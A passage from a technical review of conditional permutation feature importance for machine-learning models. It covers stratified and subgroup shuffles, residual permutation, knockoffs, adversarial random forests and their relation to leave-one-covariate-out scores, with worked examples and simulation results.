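Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, examined how the method worked in practice and found that most of the problems were in step 1. The R package party, which implemented the method, also had a threshold of 0.2, but applied it to one minus the p-value from a test of association between each pair of features, rather than to their correlation. It therefore conditioned on a feature whenever the p-value was below 0.8, which happens 80% of the time for unrelated features. Debeer and Strobl call this default too liberal in hindsight.

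The test had other weaknesses. For two continuous features, it detected only linear association, so it could miss a feature's dependence on its own square. It also became more sensitive as the data grew, and with 1,000 cases a correlation of 0.09 passed even at a threshold of 0.995. Because party chose the conditioning features once for the whole forest, a chance result in one test affected every tree.

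Debeer and Strobl's version, in the R package permimp, makes the choice separately for each tree:

1. Cut every feature at the tree's own split points, so that a feature with two split points becomes a variable with three categories.
2. Using the cases that trained the tree, test whether feature j is independent of each other feature. The test is a chi-squared test, which compares the number of cases in each combination of categories with the number expected under independence.
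3. Condition on the features for which one minus the p-value is above 0.95.
4. Build the grid, shuffle the out-of-bag cases within its cells, and average over trees as before.

Cutting the features into categories loses no information that the tree uses, because the tree's predictions depend only on which side of each split point a case falls on. The chi-squared test can also detect non-linear dependence. When Debeer and Strobl paired a feature with its exact square, the new test gave very small p-values in almost every simulated data set, and the old one did not. On the peptide data, the new program was on average more than ten times faster than the old one. Skipping any cell whose cases all end up in the same leaf saves time, since shuffling them can't change a prediction.

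The main simulation covered 20 designs with 1,000 data sets each, and Debeer and Strobl computed the scores at 16 thresholds between 0 and 1. The threshold determines which features are used for conditioning, from all of them at 0 to none at 1, which gives the marginal score.

In one design, the outcome was X1 plus X1 squared plus noise, and X2 was almost exactly X1 squared. X2 is redundant, but its marginal score was higher than X1's. As soon as the threshold dropped below 1, the new version reduced X2's score considerably, though not to zero, and barely changed X1's. The old version responded more slowly to the lower threshold because its test had not detected the dependence. The new version's scores were also more stable, especially with 1,000 cases and intermediate thresholds.

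Small cells also caused problems in these simulations. When all the features were independent, conditioning on more of them should not have changed the scores. The order of the scores stayed the same, but their size fell, and with 1,000 cases it fell drastically once the threshold was 0.5 or lower. In one design with a threshold of 0, a typical cell contained a single out-of-bag case, and the scores became small and random. Conditioning too strictly therefore does have a negative effect when the number of cases is finite, although the 2008 paper had argued that, in theory, it "has no negative effect".

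In the original twelve-feature design, the highest-scoring features depended on sample size. X1 and X2 scored higher than X5 and X6 with 200 cases but lower with 1,000. Debeer and Strobl do not settle on a cause, but they mention the settings that limit tree growth as one possibility. If larger samples led to finer grids, the scores would shift in this way, towards those of exact conditioning.

Debeer and Strobl treat the threshold as a way to move gradually between marginal and conditional importance, and recommend comparing the scores at several thresholds. They advise against going below 0.8, because below that the ranking hardly changed and the scores only shrank. A given threshold, such as 0.95, leads to stricter conditioning in a larger sample, because weaker associations then pass the test.

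### Readable subgroups for any model

A forest's split points reflect the outcome more than the dependence between features. In the running example, a tree that splits only on X1 has no split points for X2. The grid for X1 then has a single cell, so X1 keeps its marginal score of about 25 despite the correlation of 0.8.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic feature importance and effects with dependent features*, build the strata from the dependence itself. Their procedure works for any model:

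1. On the training cases, fit a decision tree that predicts feature j from the other features. The outcome plays no part.
2. Send each held-out case down this tree. The cases that reach the same leaf form a subgroup.
3. Shuffle feature j within each subgroup, and record how much the model's error rises there. Repeat the shuffle several times and average.
4. Report the rise for each subgroup. The average over subgroups, weighted by their size, is the overall conditional score.

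A standard regression tree splits cases into groups with different averages of feature j, but it can't detect groups that differ only in spread. Molnar and colleagues therefore also use transformation trees, which compare the feature's whole distribution. Both kinds of tree keep at least 30 training cases in each leaf by default.

In favourable cases the subgroups remove the dependence completely. For example, X1 may have one distribution when X2 is below 0.5 and another when it is above. Splitting at 0.5 makes X1 and X2 independent within each subgroup, so an ordinary shuffle there is an exact conditional one. But when Gaussian features are linearly dependent, as in the running example, some correlation remains in every subgroup with more than one case, however many splits the tree makes.

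Molnar and colleagues prove that unnecessary splits do not bias the score. If feature j is independent of the others, each subgroup's score has the same expected value as the marginal score, but its variance is n/nₖ times as large, where n is the number of cases and nₖ the number in the subgroup. They treat the replacement values as fresh draws, which leaves out the chance that a case gets its own value back. In a subgroup of 30 cases, that chance lowers the expected score by only about 3%, but the effect grows as subgroups shrink, so the proof can't justify very small ones.

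### Experiments with subgroups

To measure accuracy, Molnar and colleagues simulated data in which they knew the conditional distribution of X1 and could therefore calculate its true conditional score. The outcome was the sum of ten features, plus the product of X1 and X2, plus noise. They varied how X1 depended on the other features:

- X1 was independent of them.
- X1 equalled X2 plus noise (linear).
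- The average and the spread of X1 jumped depending on whether X2 and X3 were positive (non-linear).
- X1 was the sum of the nine other features plus noise (many features).

The table shows the average squared difference between a random forest's estimated and true conditional scores, taken over 1,000 repetitions with ten features. Two thirds of the cases were used for fitting and the rest for scoring. The subgroups come from transformation trees.

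| Dependence of X1 | Cases | Marginal shuffle | Forest's split points (2008 method) | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| None | 3,000 | 0.08 | 1.39 | 0.07 |
| Linear | 300 | 7.11 | 0.45 | 1.69 |
| Linear | 3,000 | 6.80 | 5.41 | 0.22 |
| Non-linear | 300 | 18.51 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| Non-linear | 3,000 | 17.56 | 6.53 | 0.16 |
| Many features | 300 | 726 | 276 | 744 |
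| Many features | 3,000 | 1,018 | 1,790 | 626 |

With 300 cases, the 2008 method did well and was the most accurate of the three for linear dependence. With 3,000 cases, it got worse in every scenario and consistently scored X1 too low, even when X1 was independent and any shuffle should have given the right answer. Overly fine strata would have this effect, and trees usually grow deeper when they have more cases. The subgroup method improved with more data and was very accurate when X1 depended on one or two features. When X1 depended on nine, the subgroup method was no better than the marginal shuffle in the small sample and only moderately better in the large one.

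Another experiment tested how well each shuffle preserved the joint distribution of the features in 42 public data sets. Subgroups from fully grown trees did better on average than every alternative. Even a single split was much better than the marginal shuffle, and trees three or four levels deep were almost as good as fully grown ones. The 2008 method was barely better than the marginal shuffle, but this comparison was unfavourable to it. Molnar and colleagues used only one tree per forest, and they point out that their measure counts broken links with features that the forest doesn't use, which can't affect its predictions.

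The subgroups can also be informative in themselves. Molnar and colleagues trained a forest to predict the number of bicycles rented per day from nine features, using 731 days of data. Temperature and year had the highest marginal scores. Year kept its score under the conditional shuffle, while temperature lost some because season and humidity also carry information about it. A tree with at most two levels divided the days into four subgroups for temperature:

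- spring and autumn days
- summer days with humidity up to about 67%
- more humid summer days
- winter days

Temperature mattered in spring, autumn and winter, much less on drier summer days, and not at all on humid ones. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. But subgroup descriptions like these are useful only while the tree is small. A tree of depth two has at most four subgroups, but one of depth five can have 32, each defined by up to five conditions.

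*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) reports a later, less favourable comparison, in which a random forest gave marginal importance to three features only because they were strongly correlated with the two that mattered. Subgroups did not properly correct the marginal scores, while the paper's own method came close to the true pattern. This is a single example from a paper with a competing method, but it fits the earlier finding that subgroups work better when a tree can easily capture the dependence between features.

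### Conditioning on many features at once

The number of cells can grow quickly with the number of conditioning features. A tree with ten splits has eleven leaves, but if each split uses a different conditioning feature and the grid extends every split across the data, the grid has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells. In the peptide data, each tree has a little over 100 out-of-bag cases, so nearly all would be alone in their cell and shuffling within cells would change almost nothing.

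*Conditional variable importance for random forests* argues that a large number of features is not a problem, because each tree's depth limits its grid and different trees condition on different combinations of features. This helps in a data set with thousands of features, since each tree uses only a fraction of them. But each tree's shuffle ignores the features that the tree doesn't split on, so dependence on those features remains uncorrected.

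Larger cells don't solve the problem either. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many conditioning features, the bins must be large to contain enough cases, and shuffling within large bins may still require substantial extrapolation. The subgroup trees had this difficulty when X1 was the sum of nine features. Each split uses one feature, and knowing that X5 is positive narrows down the sum only slightly, because each of the other eight features contributes as much as X5. A tree would run out of cases before it made enough splits to confine the sum to a small range.

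Molnar and colleagues therefore advise analysts to first check how the features depend on each other, and to use subgroups only for a feature that depends on a few others. When X1 depends on the sum of the other nine features, they recommend predicting X1 from those features with a random forest and adding random variation to the prediction. With 3,000 cases and ten features, this reduced the average squared error from 626 to 115.

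## Drawing replacement values from a model of the feature

When strata have too few cases, Molnar and colleagues recommend predicting the feature from the others and adding random variation. This requires a second model, which predicts the feature instead of the outcome, but it avoids having to divide the cases into groups. Several methods work this way, differing mainly in how they produce the random variation. Mistakes at that step can make an irrelevant feature look important.

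### Shuffling the residuals

The simplest version is residual permutation, which Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, developed into a statistical test. If f is the trained model of the outcome, the score of feature j takes five steps:

1. Fit a second model, g, that predicts feature j from all the other features. The outcome plays no part.
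2. For each held-out case, compute the residual, which is the actual value of feature j minus the value that g predicts.
3. Shuffle the residuals across the cases. Add each case's new residual to its own prediction from g to get the replacement value.
4. Run the altered cases through f, without retraining it, and record the rise in average loss.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new shuffles and average the results.

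In the running example, X1 has variance one and a correlation of 0.8 with X2, so it splits into a part that X2 predicts and a part that it doesn't:

X1 = 0.8·X2 + 0.6·W

Here W is Gaussian with variance one and independent of X2. The best possible g predicts 0.8·X2 and leaves the residual 0.6·W. After the shuffle, each case has a residual 0.6·W′ from some other case, so the prediction of the correct model, 5·X1, changes by

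5 · 0.6 · (W − W′) = 3·(W − W′)

The average squared error rises by 9 · 2 = 18, so the halved score is 9, compared with a marginal score of 25. X2 still scores 0 because the correct model doesn't use it.

The four invented cases from the marginal calculation show the difference. Each case now also needs a value of X2, and the same permutation that shuffled the X1 values shuffles the residuals.

| Y | X1 | X2 | X1 predicted by g | Residual | Shuffled residual | New X1 | New prediction of Y | New squared error |
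|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.25 |
| −2.5 | −0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 0.25 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| −7.0 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −3.0 | 16.00 |

The average error rises from about 0.6 to about 12.6, so the halved score is 6, compared with 34 for the marginal shuffle of the same cases. The last case accounts for much of the gap. The marginal shuffle gave it an X1 of 1.0, which is very unlikely when X2 is −1.5, while the residual shuffle gives it −0.6.

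For any linear model with Gaussian features, the halved score is the squared coefficient times the feature's conditional variance given the other features. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) derive this formula in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*. For X1, it gives 25 · 0.36 = 9.

### When the residuals depend on the other features

Any case can receive any other case's residual, so the method assumes that residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the replacement values approach the correct conditional distribution as g improves. Gaussian features always satisfy the assumption, but Du and colleagues call it restrictive in general.

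The parabola from the discussion of dependence shows how badly residual permutation can fail. Let X1 be Gaussian with variance one and let X2 equal 3·X1², this time without noise. If X2 is 12, X1 must be either 2 or −2, and the best prediction of X1 is their average, 0. The prediction is also 0 for every other value of X2, so the residual is X1 itself and residual permutation is the same as marginal permutation. Suppose the outcome is X1² plus noise and the model is f = X1². X1 then adds no information beyond X2, and a proper conditional replacement can change only its sign, which leaves every prediction unchanged and gives a score of 0. Residual permutation instead gives a halved score of 2 and creates impossible cases such as X1 = 0 with X2 = 12. A better g can't help, because no function of X2 predicts X1 any better.

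The same failure would not affect the score if the model were 5·X1, because a linear model's score depends only on the average squared residual, which is correct here. So the assumption matters most for flexible outcome models, which are the models people usually want to explain.

Milder violations are common. Room counts vary more among large houses than among small flats, so a residual from a large house can add several rooms to a flat of 40 square metres. Residual permutation can also push a feature beyond its limits. Borgonovo and colleagues simulated two features spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the replacement values fell outside that range.

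### Transforming the features to Gaussian first

Borgonovo and colleagues keep replacement values in range by shuffling the residuals on a different scale:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores. The median becomes 0, the value that 97.5% of cases fall below becomes about 1.96, and so on, so that each feature follows the bell curve.
2. Predict the normal score of feature j from the normal scores of the other features, and compute the residuals.
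3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the new normal scores back to the original scale, using the same correspondence in reverse.

Even an extreme new score converts to a value at the edge of the observed range, never beyond it. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered data follow the same distribution as the original data if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features, which means the normal scores must be jointly Gaussian as well as Gaussian one at a time. The parabola violates this condition. Its X2 has high normal scores at both ends of X1, which can't happen with jointly Gaussian variables, and the transformed procedure fails in the same way as the plain one.

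Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation satisfies the condition exactly, because it links X1 and X2 with a Gaussian copula. At a correlation of 0.9, the correct conditional halved score of X1 and X2 is about 0.017, a fifth of its value under independence. They therefore rank below X7, whose coefficient is half as large, and above only the irrelevant X6. Borgonovo and colleagues applied their procedure to 50 simulated data sets. The estimates nearly matched the correct scores for the linear regression and the neural network. For the random forest, they were much closer to the correct scores than the marginal scores had been, but they varied more. Changing the replacement values cannot correct the forest's larger prediction errors.

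### Tests with neural networks and forests

A score estimated from data is rarely exactly zero, so an analyst who wants to discard irrelevant features needs a test. The test's false positive rate is the share of irrelevant features it classifies as important, and analysts usually aim for 5%. Its power is the share of relevant features it detects.

Chamma and colleagues show why marginal permutation fails such a test even with unlimited test cases. In a linear model, if a feature's true coefficient is zero, its unhalved score approaches twice the product of its fitted coefficient, its dependence on the other features and the errors in those features' coefficients. If the fitted model in the running example is 4·X1 + X2, this gives 2 · 1 · 0.8 · (5 − 4) = 1.6 for X2, or 0.8 after halving, as found earlier. More test cases only make this 0.8 easier to distinguish from zero. Residual permutation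 removes this term because the replacement values keep X2's dependence on X1.

Their method uses a deep neural network for the outcome and a random forest as g. For each test case, they average the rise in loss over many shuffles. They then divide the mean over all cases by its estimated standard deviation and compare the ratio with a standard Gaussian to obtain a p-value.

The first simulation had 300 cases and 100 Gaussian features in ten blocks of ten, with correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 inside each block. One feature from each of five blocks determined the outcome:

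Y = X1 + 2·log(1 + 2·X11² + (X21 + 1)²) + X31·X41 + noise

With the same neural network, marginal and residual permutation ranked the relevant features above the irrelevant ones about equally well, so the correction would have barely helped an analyst who only wanted a ranking. But as the correlation rose, the false positive rate went above 5% with marginal permutation and stayed at 5% with residual permutation.

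Chamma and colleagues then compared their method with several others on 1,000 cases and 50 features, with correlations of 0.8 and five kinds of outcome. The table covers the methods most relevant here, including the knockoff copies explained below.

| Outcome model | How the method disables a feature | False positives controlled | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | Residual permutation | yes | high |
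| Neural network | Marginal permutation | not in every scenario | high |
| Random forest | Residual permutation | yes | low |
| Random forest | Knockoff copies | yes | low |
| Random forest | Removal and refitting (LOCO) | yes | low |
| Random forest | Shuffling in strata from the forest's split points | not in every scenario | high |

Residual permutation had high power when the outcome model was a network and low power when it was a forest. Much of the method's advantage over its competitors therefore comes from the outcome model. The networks predicted well when the outcome depended on products of features, but the forests did not. A fairer comparison used the same kind of network for residual permutation and LOCO. Both methods ranked the features well and controlled false positives, but LOCO took far longer because it had to train a new network for every feature.

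In their main application, Chamma and colleagues used brain scans and social data from 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to predict age, cognitive ability, mood and habits such as smoking. For age, marginal permutation found 66 important brain features, and residual permutation rejected 16 of them. The researchers attribute such disagreements to correlations between brain features. That is plausible, but we don't know which features truly matter, and the explanation is less certain because the marginal test also kept to the 5% rate when they simulated outcomes from the UK Biobank features. They explain that result by the weak correlations in those data.

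### What errors in the two models do to the scores

Both f and g contain errors in practice, and the effect on an irrelevant feature depends on the two errors together. Suppose the fitted outcome model in the running example is (5 − w)·X1 + w·X2, so that w is the weight it wrongly gives to X2. Suppose also that g predicts X2 as b·X1, where the correct slope is 0.8. With d = 0.8 − b for the error in the slope, the halved score of X2 is

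w² · (0.2·d + d²)

| Weight on X2 (w) | Slope 0 (marginal shuffle) | Slope 0.4 | Slope 0.7 | Slope 0.8 (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.0075 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0024 | 0.0003 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score is zero if either model is right, and small if both are nearly right. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove a general form of this result, known as double robustness. For a feature that adds nothing beyond the others, the conditional score converges to zero if the replacement values approach the correct distribution, or if the outcome model stops relying on the feature as the training data grow. The result holds for any method of drawing the values, under some technical conditions on the loss and the model.

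LOCO lacks this protection because it compares the errors of two separately trained models, and those errors need not cancel. For linear models and Gaussian features, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that the average error for an irrelevant feature shrinks in proportion to 1/n with LOCO and 1/n² with residual permutation, where n is the number of training cases. If X1 and X2 were the only features in the running example, 1,000 training cases would give an average error for X2 of about −0.001 with LOCO and 0.000001 with residual permutation. Both are negligible next to a score of 9, but the difference matters when testing whether a feature's importance is zero or only close to zero.

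They also added an irrelevant feature to five real data sets, building it from the existing features plus noise so that they could vary its correlation with those features. Conditional scores for this feature were almost zero for every model and every correlation. Marginal scores were usually small too, except with neural networks at high correlations. So the second kind of protection, a model that doesn't rely on useless features, often works in practice, and careful replacement values made the most difference for neural networks.

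Errors in g do change the score of a feature that matters. If g predicts X1 with a slope of 0.7 instead of 0.8, the halved score of X1 under the correct model is 25 · (0.36 + 0.01) = 9.25, and with a slope of 0 it is 25. Errors in f also change the score. The model 4·X1 + X2 gives X1 a halved score of 7.2, even when g is perfect.

A g that fits too closely has the opposite effect. Chamma and colleagues train g on the test cases themselves, so a forest with very deep trees could partly memorise the values it predicts. If this cut the residuals for X1 to half their proper size, the replacement values would stay too close to the originals and the score would fall from 9 to 2.25. Trees that are too shallow leave some of the dependence in the residuals. When Chamma and colleagues limited the trees to a depth of one or two, the test no longer controlled false positives.

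Halving the score is the right correction when each case gets one replacement value. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also consider drawing m replacement values for each case and averaging the model's predictions before computing the error. The uncorrected score is then (1 + 1/m) times the corrected one. For X1, the uncorrected score is 18 with one draw, 13.5 with two and 9.09 with a hundred, and dividing by 1 + 1/m gives 9 in each case. In their simulations, using many draws made scores slightly more accurate for important features and slightly less accurate for irrelevant ones.

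### Testing whether a score is zero

Reyero Lobo and colleagues dispute the test that Chamma and colleagues used. For an irrelevant feature, both the score and its variability shrink towards zero as the amount of data grows, so the ratio between them need not follow a standard Gaussian. In their simulations, too many irrelevant features passed the uncorrected test, whereas Chamma and colleagues had found that the false positive rate was well controlled. The results may differ partly because the two groups compute the standard deviation differently.

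One correction adds a small amount to the standard error, but the size of that amount turned out to be hard to choose. An amount proportional to 1/n² was too small to control false positives, even with linear models. An amount proportional to 1/n worked for linear outcomes but not reliably for outcomes with products of up to three features. An amount proportional to 1/√n controlled false positives for residual permutation, but it produced none where 5% would have been acceptable, which suggests that it loses statistical power.

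Reyero Lobo and colleagues got better results from the Wilcoxon test, which compares each case's loss before and after the replacement and ranks the differences by size. On breast cancer data with 569 patients and 30 features, this test found important features and controlled false positives, while the 1/n correction found no important features.

The Wilcoxon test also comes with a bound on the damage that bad replacement values can do:

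false positive rate ≤ chosen rate + distance between the distribution used and the correct one

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it is 0.03, a test run at the 5% level has a false positive rate of at most 8%. The distance is measured over the replacement values for all the test cases together, so small errors in each value can add up over a large test set and make the bound useless. The bound also doesn't depend on the outcome model f, so the actual rate may be much lower if f ignores the feature.

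### Knockoffs

Residual permutation builds replacement values for one feature at a time. Model-X knockoffs, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, are artificial copies of all the features at once. Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, state the two conditions that the copies must meet:

- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. With three features, for instance, an analyst could exchange X1 and X3 with their copies, and no statistical property of the six columns would change.
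- Once the original features are known, the knockoffs carry no information about the outcome. An analyst can ensure this by generating them without looking at Y.

Knockoffs were first used to select features. An analyst adds the copies to the data, trains a model on twice as many features, and keeps only the features that clearly outperform their copies. This method requires a model that scores its features, and it works poorly when there are few features. Watson and Wright instead train the model on the original features only. They then replace one feature in the test cases with its knockoff, record the rise in loss for each case, and test whether the average rise is above zero. They use a paired t-test, or an exact permutation test in small samples. They don't have to refit the model, and they can use one set of knockoffs for every feature.

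*Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (Blesch, Watson and Wright, 2022) gives the covariances that knockoffs of Gaussian features must have. A knockoff of X1 has the same correlation with X2 as X1 does, 0.8 in the running example. Its correlation with X1 is 1 − s, where the analyst chooses s within limits. Replacing X1 with this knockoff gives the correct model a halved score of 25·s. If s is the same for both features, it can be at most 0.4, which gives a score of 10. If s differs between the features, the score of X1 can be anything from 0 to 18.

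Residual permutation gives 9 because its replacement value depends on the original only through X2, which corresponds to s = 0.36. Knockoffs do not have to use this value of s. An irrelevant feature has an expected score of zero whatever s is, so knockoffs are suitable for testing whether a feature matters, but the size of a knockoff score depends partly on how the analyst made the copies.

Borgonovo and colleagues also tried knockoffs after their Gaussian transformation, and state that knockoffs and shuffled residuals estimate the same quantity. By the calculation above, that is true only for a particular choice of s. The two procedures gave similar results in Hooker and Mentch's simulation, but in the Boston housing data the unhalved score for the share of land zoned for large lots fell from about 220 to 0.72 with shuffled residuals and only to 54 with knockoffs. In a linear Gaussian case,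 the choice of s can at most double the score, which is too little to explain this gap, so at least one of the procedures probably misrepresents the dependence in these data.

Watson and Wright simulated 10,000 data sets with 1,000 cases and ten correlated Gaussian features, whose coefficients rose from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The test kept to a 5% false positive rate with linear regression, forests, neural networks and support vector machines. It detected strong effects every time, except when the model was a linear regression and the outcome was non-linear. In a comparison with 300 cases and 1,000 features, it had more power than the original knockoff method when the features were independent, but less when neighbouring features had correlations above 0.5.

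These simulations favoured the method because both the features and the knockoffs were Gaussian. Watson and Wright acknowledge that the test can lose power and fail to control false positives if the knockoffs are poor. They also cite a proof that no efficient algorithm can generate useful knockoffs for every distribution.

*Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) proposes a test that, for continuous features, requires estimating only conditional averages instead of whole distributions. It also works without setting aside test cases, which leaves more data for detecting real effects.

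### Samplers for categorical features

Adding a residual to a prediction makes little sense for a category such as neighbourhood. Even for a yes-or-no feature coded as 1 and 0, a prediction of 0.3 plus a residual of 0.4 gives 0.7, which is neither 0 nor 1. Gaussian knockoffs have the same problem.

Blesch and colleagues use sequential knockoffs, an algorithm that handles one feature at a time. For a continuous feature, it fits a penalised linear regression on the other features and the knockoffs made so far, then draws the new value from a Gaussian centred on the prediction. For a categorical feature, it fits a logistic regression and draws a category using the predicted probabilities.

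The simulation had four features, two of which affected the outcome. One relevant and one irrelevant feature had ten categories each, and the outcome model was a forest. For the relevant categorical feature, the test with sequential knockoffs reached a power of about 90% with 2,000 cases. Gaussian knockoffs reached only about 50% with 7,000 cases, and knockoffs from a deep neural network about 70%. The false positive rate stayed near 5% with all three, so the unsuitable samplers here made the test more likely to miss a real effect, but not to report a false one. All three did well with yes-or-no features.

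Blesch and colleagues also predicted the prices of 4,463 round diamonds. Marginal permutation gave high scores to length, width, depth and weight in carats, while sequential knockoffs, subgroups and LOCO all gave higher scores to weight, colour and clarity. Blesch and colleagues explain that a round diamond's weight is approximately length × width × depth × 0.0061, so the three dimensions add nothing once the weight is known. But by the same formula, weight adds almost nothing once the dimensions are known, so exact conditioning should have given it a low score too. A sampler based on linear regression can't reproduce a product exactly, which may be why weight still scored high under sequential knockoffs.

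*Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* argues that knockoffs satisfy stricter conditions than a conditional score needs. The paper draws replacement values from an adversarial random forest, which learns the joint distribution of continuous and categorical features as follows:

1. Shuffle every column separately to create synthetic cases without any dependence.
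2. Train a forest to tell real cases from synthetic ones. Its splits pick up the dependence that the synthetic cases lack.
3. Generate new synthetic cases from within the forest's leaves, and train a new forest to tell these from the real ones.
4. Repeat until the forest does no better than guessing. The features are then treated as independent within each leaf.

To replace feature j in a case, the method weights each leaf by how well the case's other features fit it, picks a leaf at random using these weights, and draws a value of feature j from that leaf. Averaging the rise in loss over several draws per case makes the score more stable. Analysts can also condition on only some of the other features without retraining the forest.

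Leaf size involves the same trade-off as the choice between coarse and fine strata. Large leaves may lead to too many false positives, and very small ones reduce the test's power. The minimum number of cases per leaf controls this trade-off.

### Computing costs

Residual permutation needs a separate model g for each feature, with all the other features as inputs. Chamma and colleagues report that computing time grows in proportion to the number of cases and to the square of the number of features. In a comparison of methods, Du and colleagues put conditional permutation and LOCO in the class that needs the most computation, and marginal permutation in the class that needs the least.

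That rating is too harsh when g is much simpler than f. Reyero Lobo and colleagues modelled each feature with a penalised linear regression and the outcome with boosted trees or a combination of several models. Their method was much faster than LOCO, which had to refit the outcome model for each feature. When all the models were linear, the two methods took about the same time. The researchers expect simple models of the features to suffice in many applications, for example when all the features come from the same measuring device. g can also be trained on cases with no recorded outcome.

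An adversarial random forest or a knockoff generator needs only one run for all the features, but that run can be long. When Watson and Wright applied their test to the activity of 13,064 genes in 94 breast tumour samples, generating the knockoffs took about 49 hours.

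## What conditional importance measures and why redundant features score near zero

Stratified shuffles, shuffled residuals and knockoffs all keep the trained model and change the data. With leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the analyst removes the feature, refits the model and measures how much the error on held-out cases rises. With squared error and the best possible models, this rise equals half the conditional score. Both the rise and the conditional score are small whenever other features can replace the removed one, and researchers disagree about whether that is a flaw.

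### Why the two scores agree

Let μ(X) be the best possible prediction from all the features, which is the average of Y among cases with the values X. Let Z stand for every feature except Xj. The best prediction without Xj is then the average of μ(X) among cases with the same Z. Call it m(Z). The error of the reduced model has two parts:

Y − m(Z) = [Y − μ(X)] + [μ(X) − m(Z)]

The first part averages zero at every value of X, so it is uncorrelated with the second, and the average squares add up. The first part is the error of the full model, so removing Xj raises the average squared error by E[(μ(X) − m(Z))²]. Since m(Z) is the average of μ(X) for a given Z, this is a variance:

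LOCO = E[ Var(μ(X) | Z) ]

For the conditional score, let X′ be the same case after a fresh draw of Xj given Z. By the same argument, the error rises by E[(μ(X) − μ(X′))²]. Among cases with the same Z, μ(X) and μ(X′) are independent draws from one distribution, so their squared difference averages twice the variance. Halving it gives

halved conditional score = E[ Var(μ(X) | Z) ]

Both scores therefore measure how much the prediction still varies once all the other features are known. Du and colleagues prove the equality this way. Hooker and Mentch had derived it for linear models in 2019, but the 2021 version of their theorem left out the factor of two. Reyero Lobo and colleagues later corrected this omission.

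In the running example, the full model has an average squared error of 1. The best model without X1 predicts 4·X2 and leaves 9 of the 25 units of signal unexplained, which raises the error to 10. The LOCO score of X1 is therefore 9, the same as its halved conditional score. Removing X2 leaves the model 5·X1 unchanged, so X2 scores 0. On the four invented cases, 4·X2 predicts 2, 0, 4 and −6, and the average error rises by 5.25, compared with a halved score of 6 from shuffling the residuals.

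### When they differ

The proof depends on squared error. With absolute error, refitting without X1 in the running example would raise the average error by 1.73, and conditional replacement would raise it by 2.68. The ratio of the second increase to the first is 1.55 here, but it approaches 2 when the signal is weak and 1.41 when it is strong, so no fixed correction can make the scores match.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues' variant avoids this problem by averaging the predictions over many replacement draws. In the running example, the average of 5·X1′ is 4·X2, which is the refitted model's prediction. Averaging therefore recovers the LOCO value without refitting. It also works for losses such as classification accuracy, where the best prediction depends only on the average outcome given the features.

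LOCO and halved conditional scores also differ when the fitted model is imperfect. The earlier model, 4·X1 + X2, has an average error of 1.4. If the refitted models are the best possible, LOCO gives X1 a score of 10 − 1.4 = 8.6, while its halved conditional score is 7.2. LOCO gives X2 a score of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, because the model without it predicts better, while exact conditional replacement gives it 0. As *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* notes, LOCO is sure to reach its target quantity only if both fitted models approach the best possible ones.

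Random forests can give very inaccurate estimates of conditional importance when features are correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, simulated a linear outcome with 21 equally correlated features and estimated LOCO with standard random forests. They rescaled the score so that correlation should not have affected it, but the estimates still fell further below the true value as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first and then a forest to its residuals largely removed this underestimation.

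### How correlation shrinks the score

In a linear model, the conditional score is the squared coefficient β² times the variance of Xj that the other features leave unexplained. If X1 and X2 have variance one and correlation ρ, and X1 is related only to X2, then X2 accounts for ρ² of X1's variance and leaves 1 − ρ², so

score of X1 = β² · (1 − ρ²)

The table applies this to the running example, with β = 5, for several correlations.

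| Correlation | Score of X1 | Signal that X2 can replace | Coefficient that gives an independent feature the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 | 4.33 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 16 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 | 20.25 | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | 2.44 | 22.56 | 1.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 24.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 0 |

A correlation of 0.5 lowers X1's score by only a quarter, but increasing the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the score by almost nine tenths. With more features, 1 − ρ² is replaced by the share of X1's variance that all the others together leave unexplained, which can be small even when every pairwise correlation is low. If one feature is the sum of nine independent features with equal variances, its correlation with each of them is only 0.33, but together they determine it completely, so its score is zero.

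The shrinkage assumes a fixed coefficient. In the earlier example with fixed covariances and a correlation of −0.5, each halved marginal score was 0.64. Each conditional score is 0.64 · 0.75 = 0.48, which is still three times what either feature explains alone.

### Copies and one-way redundancy

In the earlier example, the data contain X1 in both metres and feet. Removing either column and refitting the model does not make its predictions worse, because the other column contains the same information. Both columns therefore score zero. Conditional replacement also gives zero, because only one length in metres matches a given length in feet, so the replacement value equals the original. Unlike the marginal scores, these zeros do not depend on how the model divides the weight between the columns.

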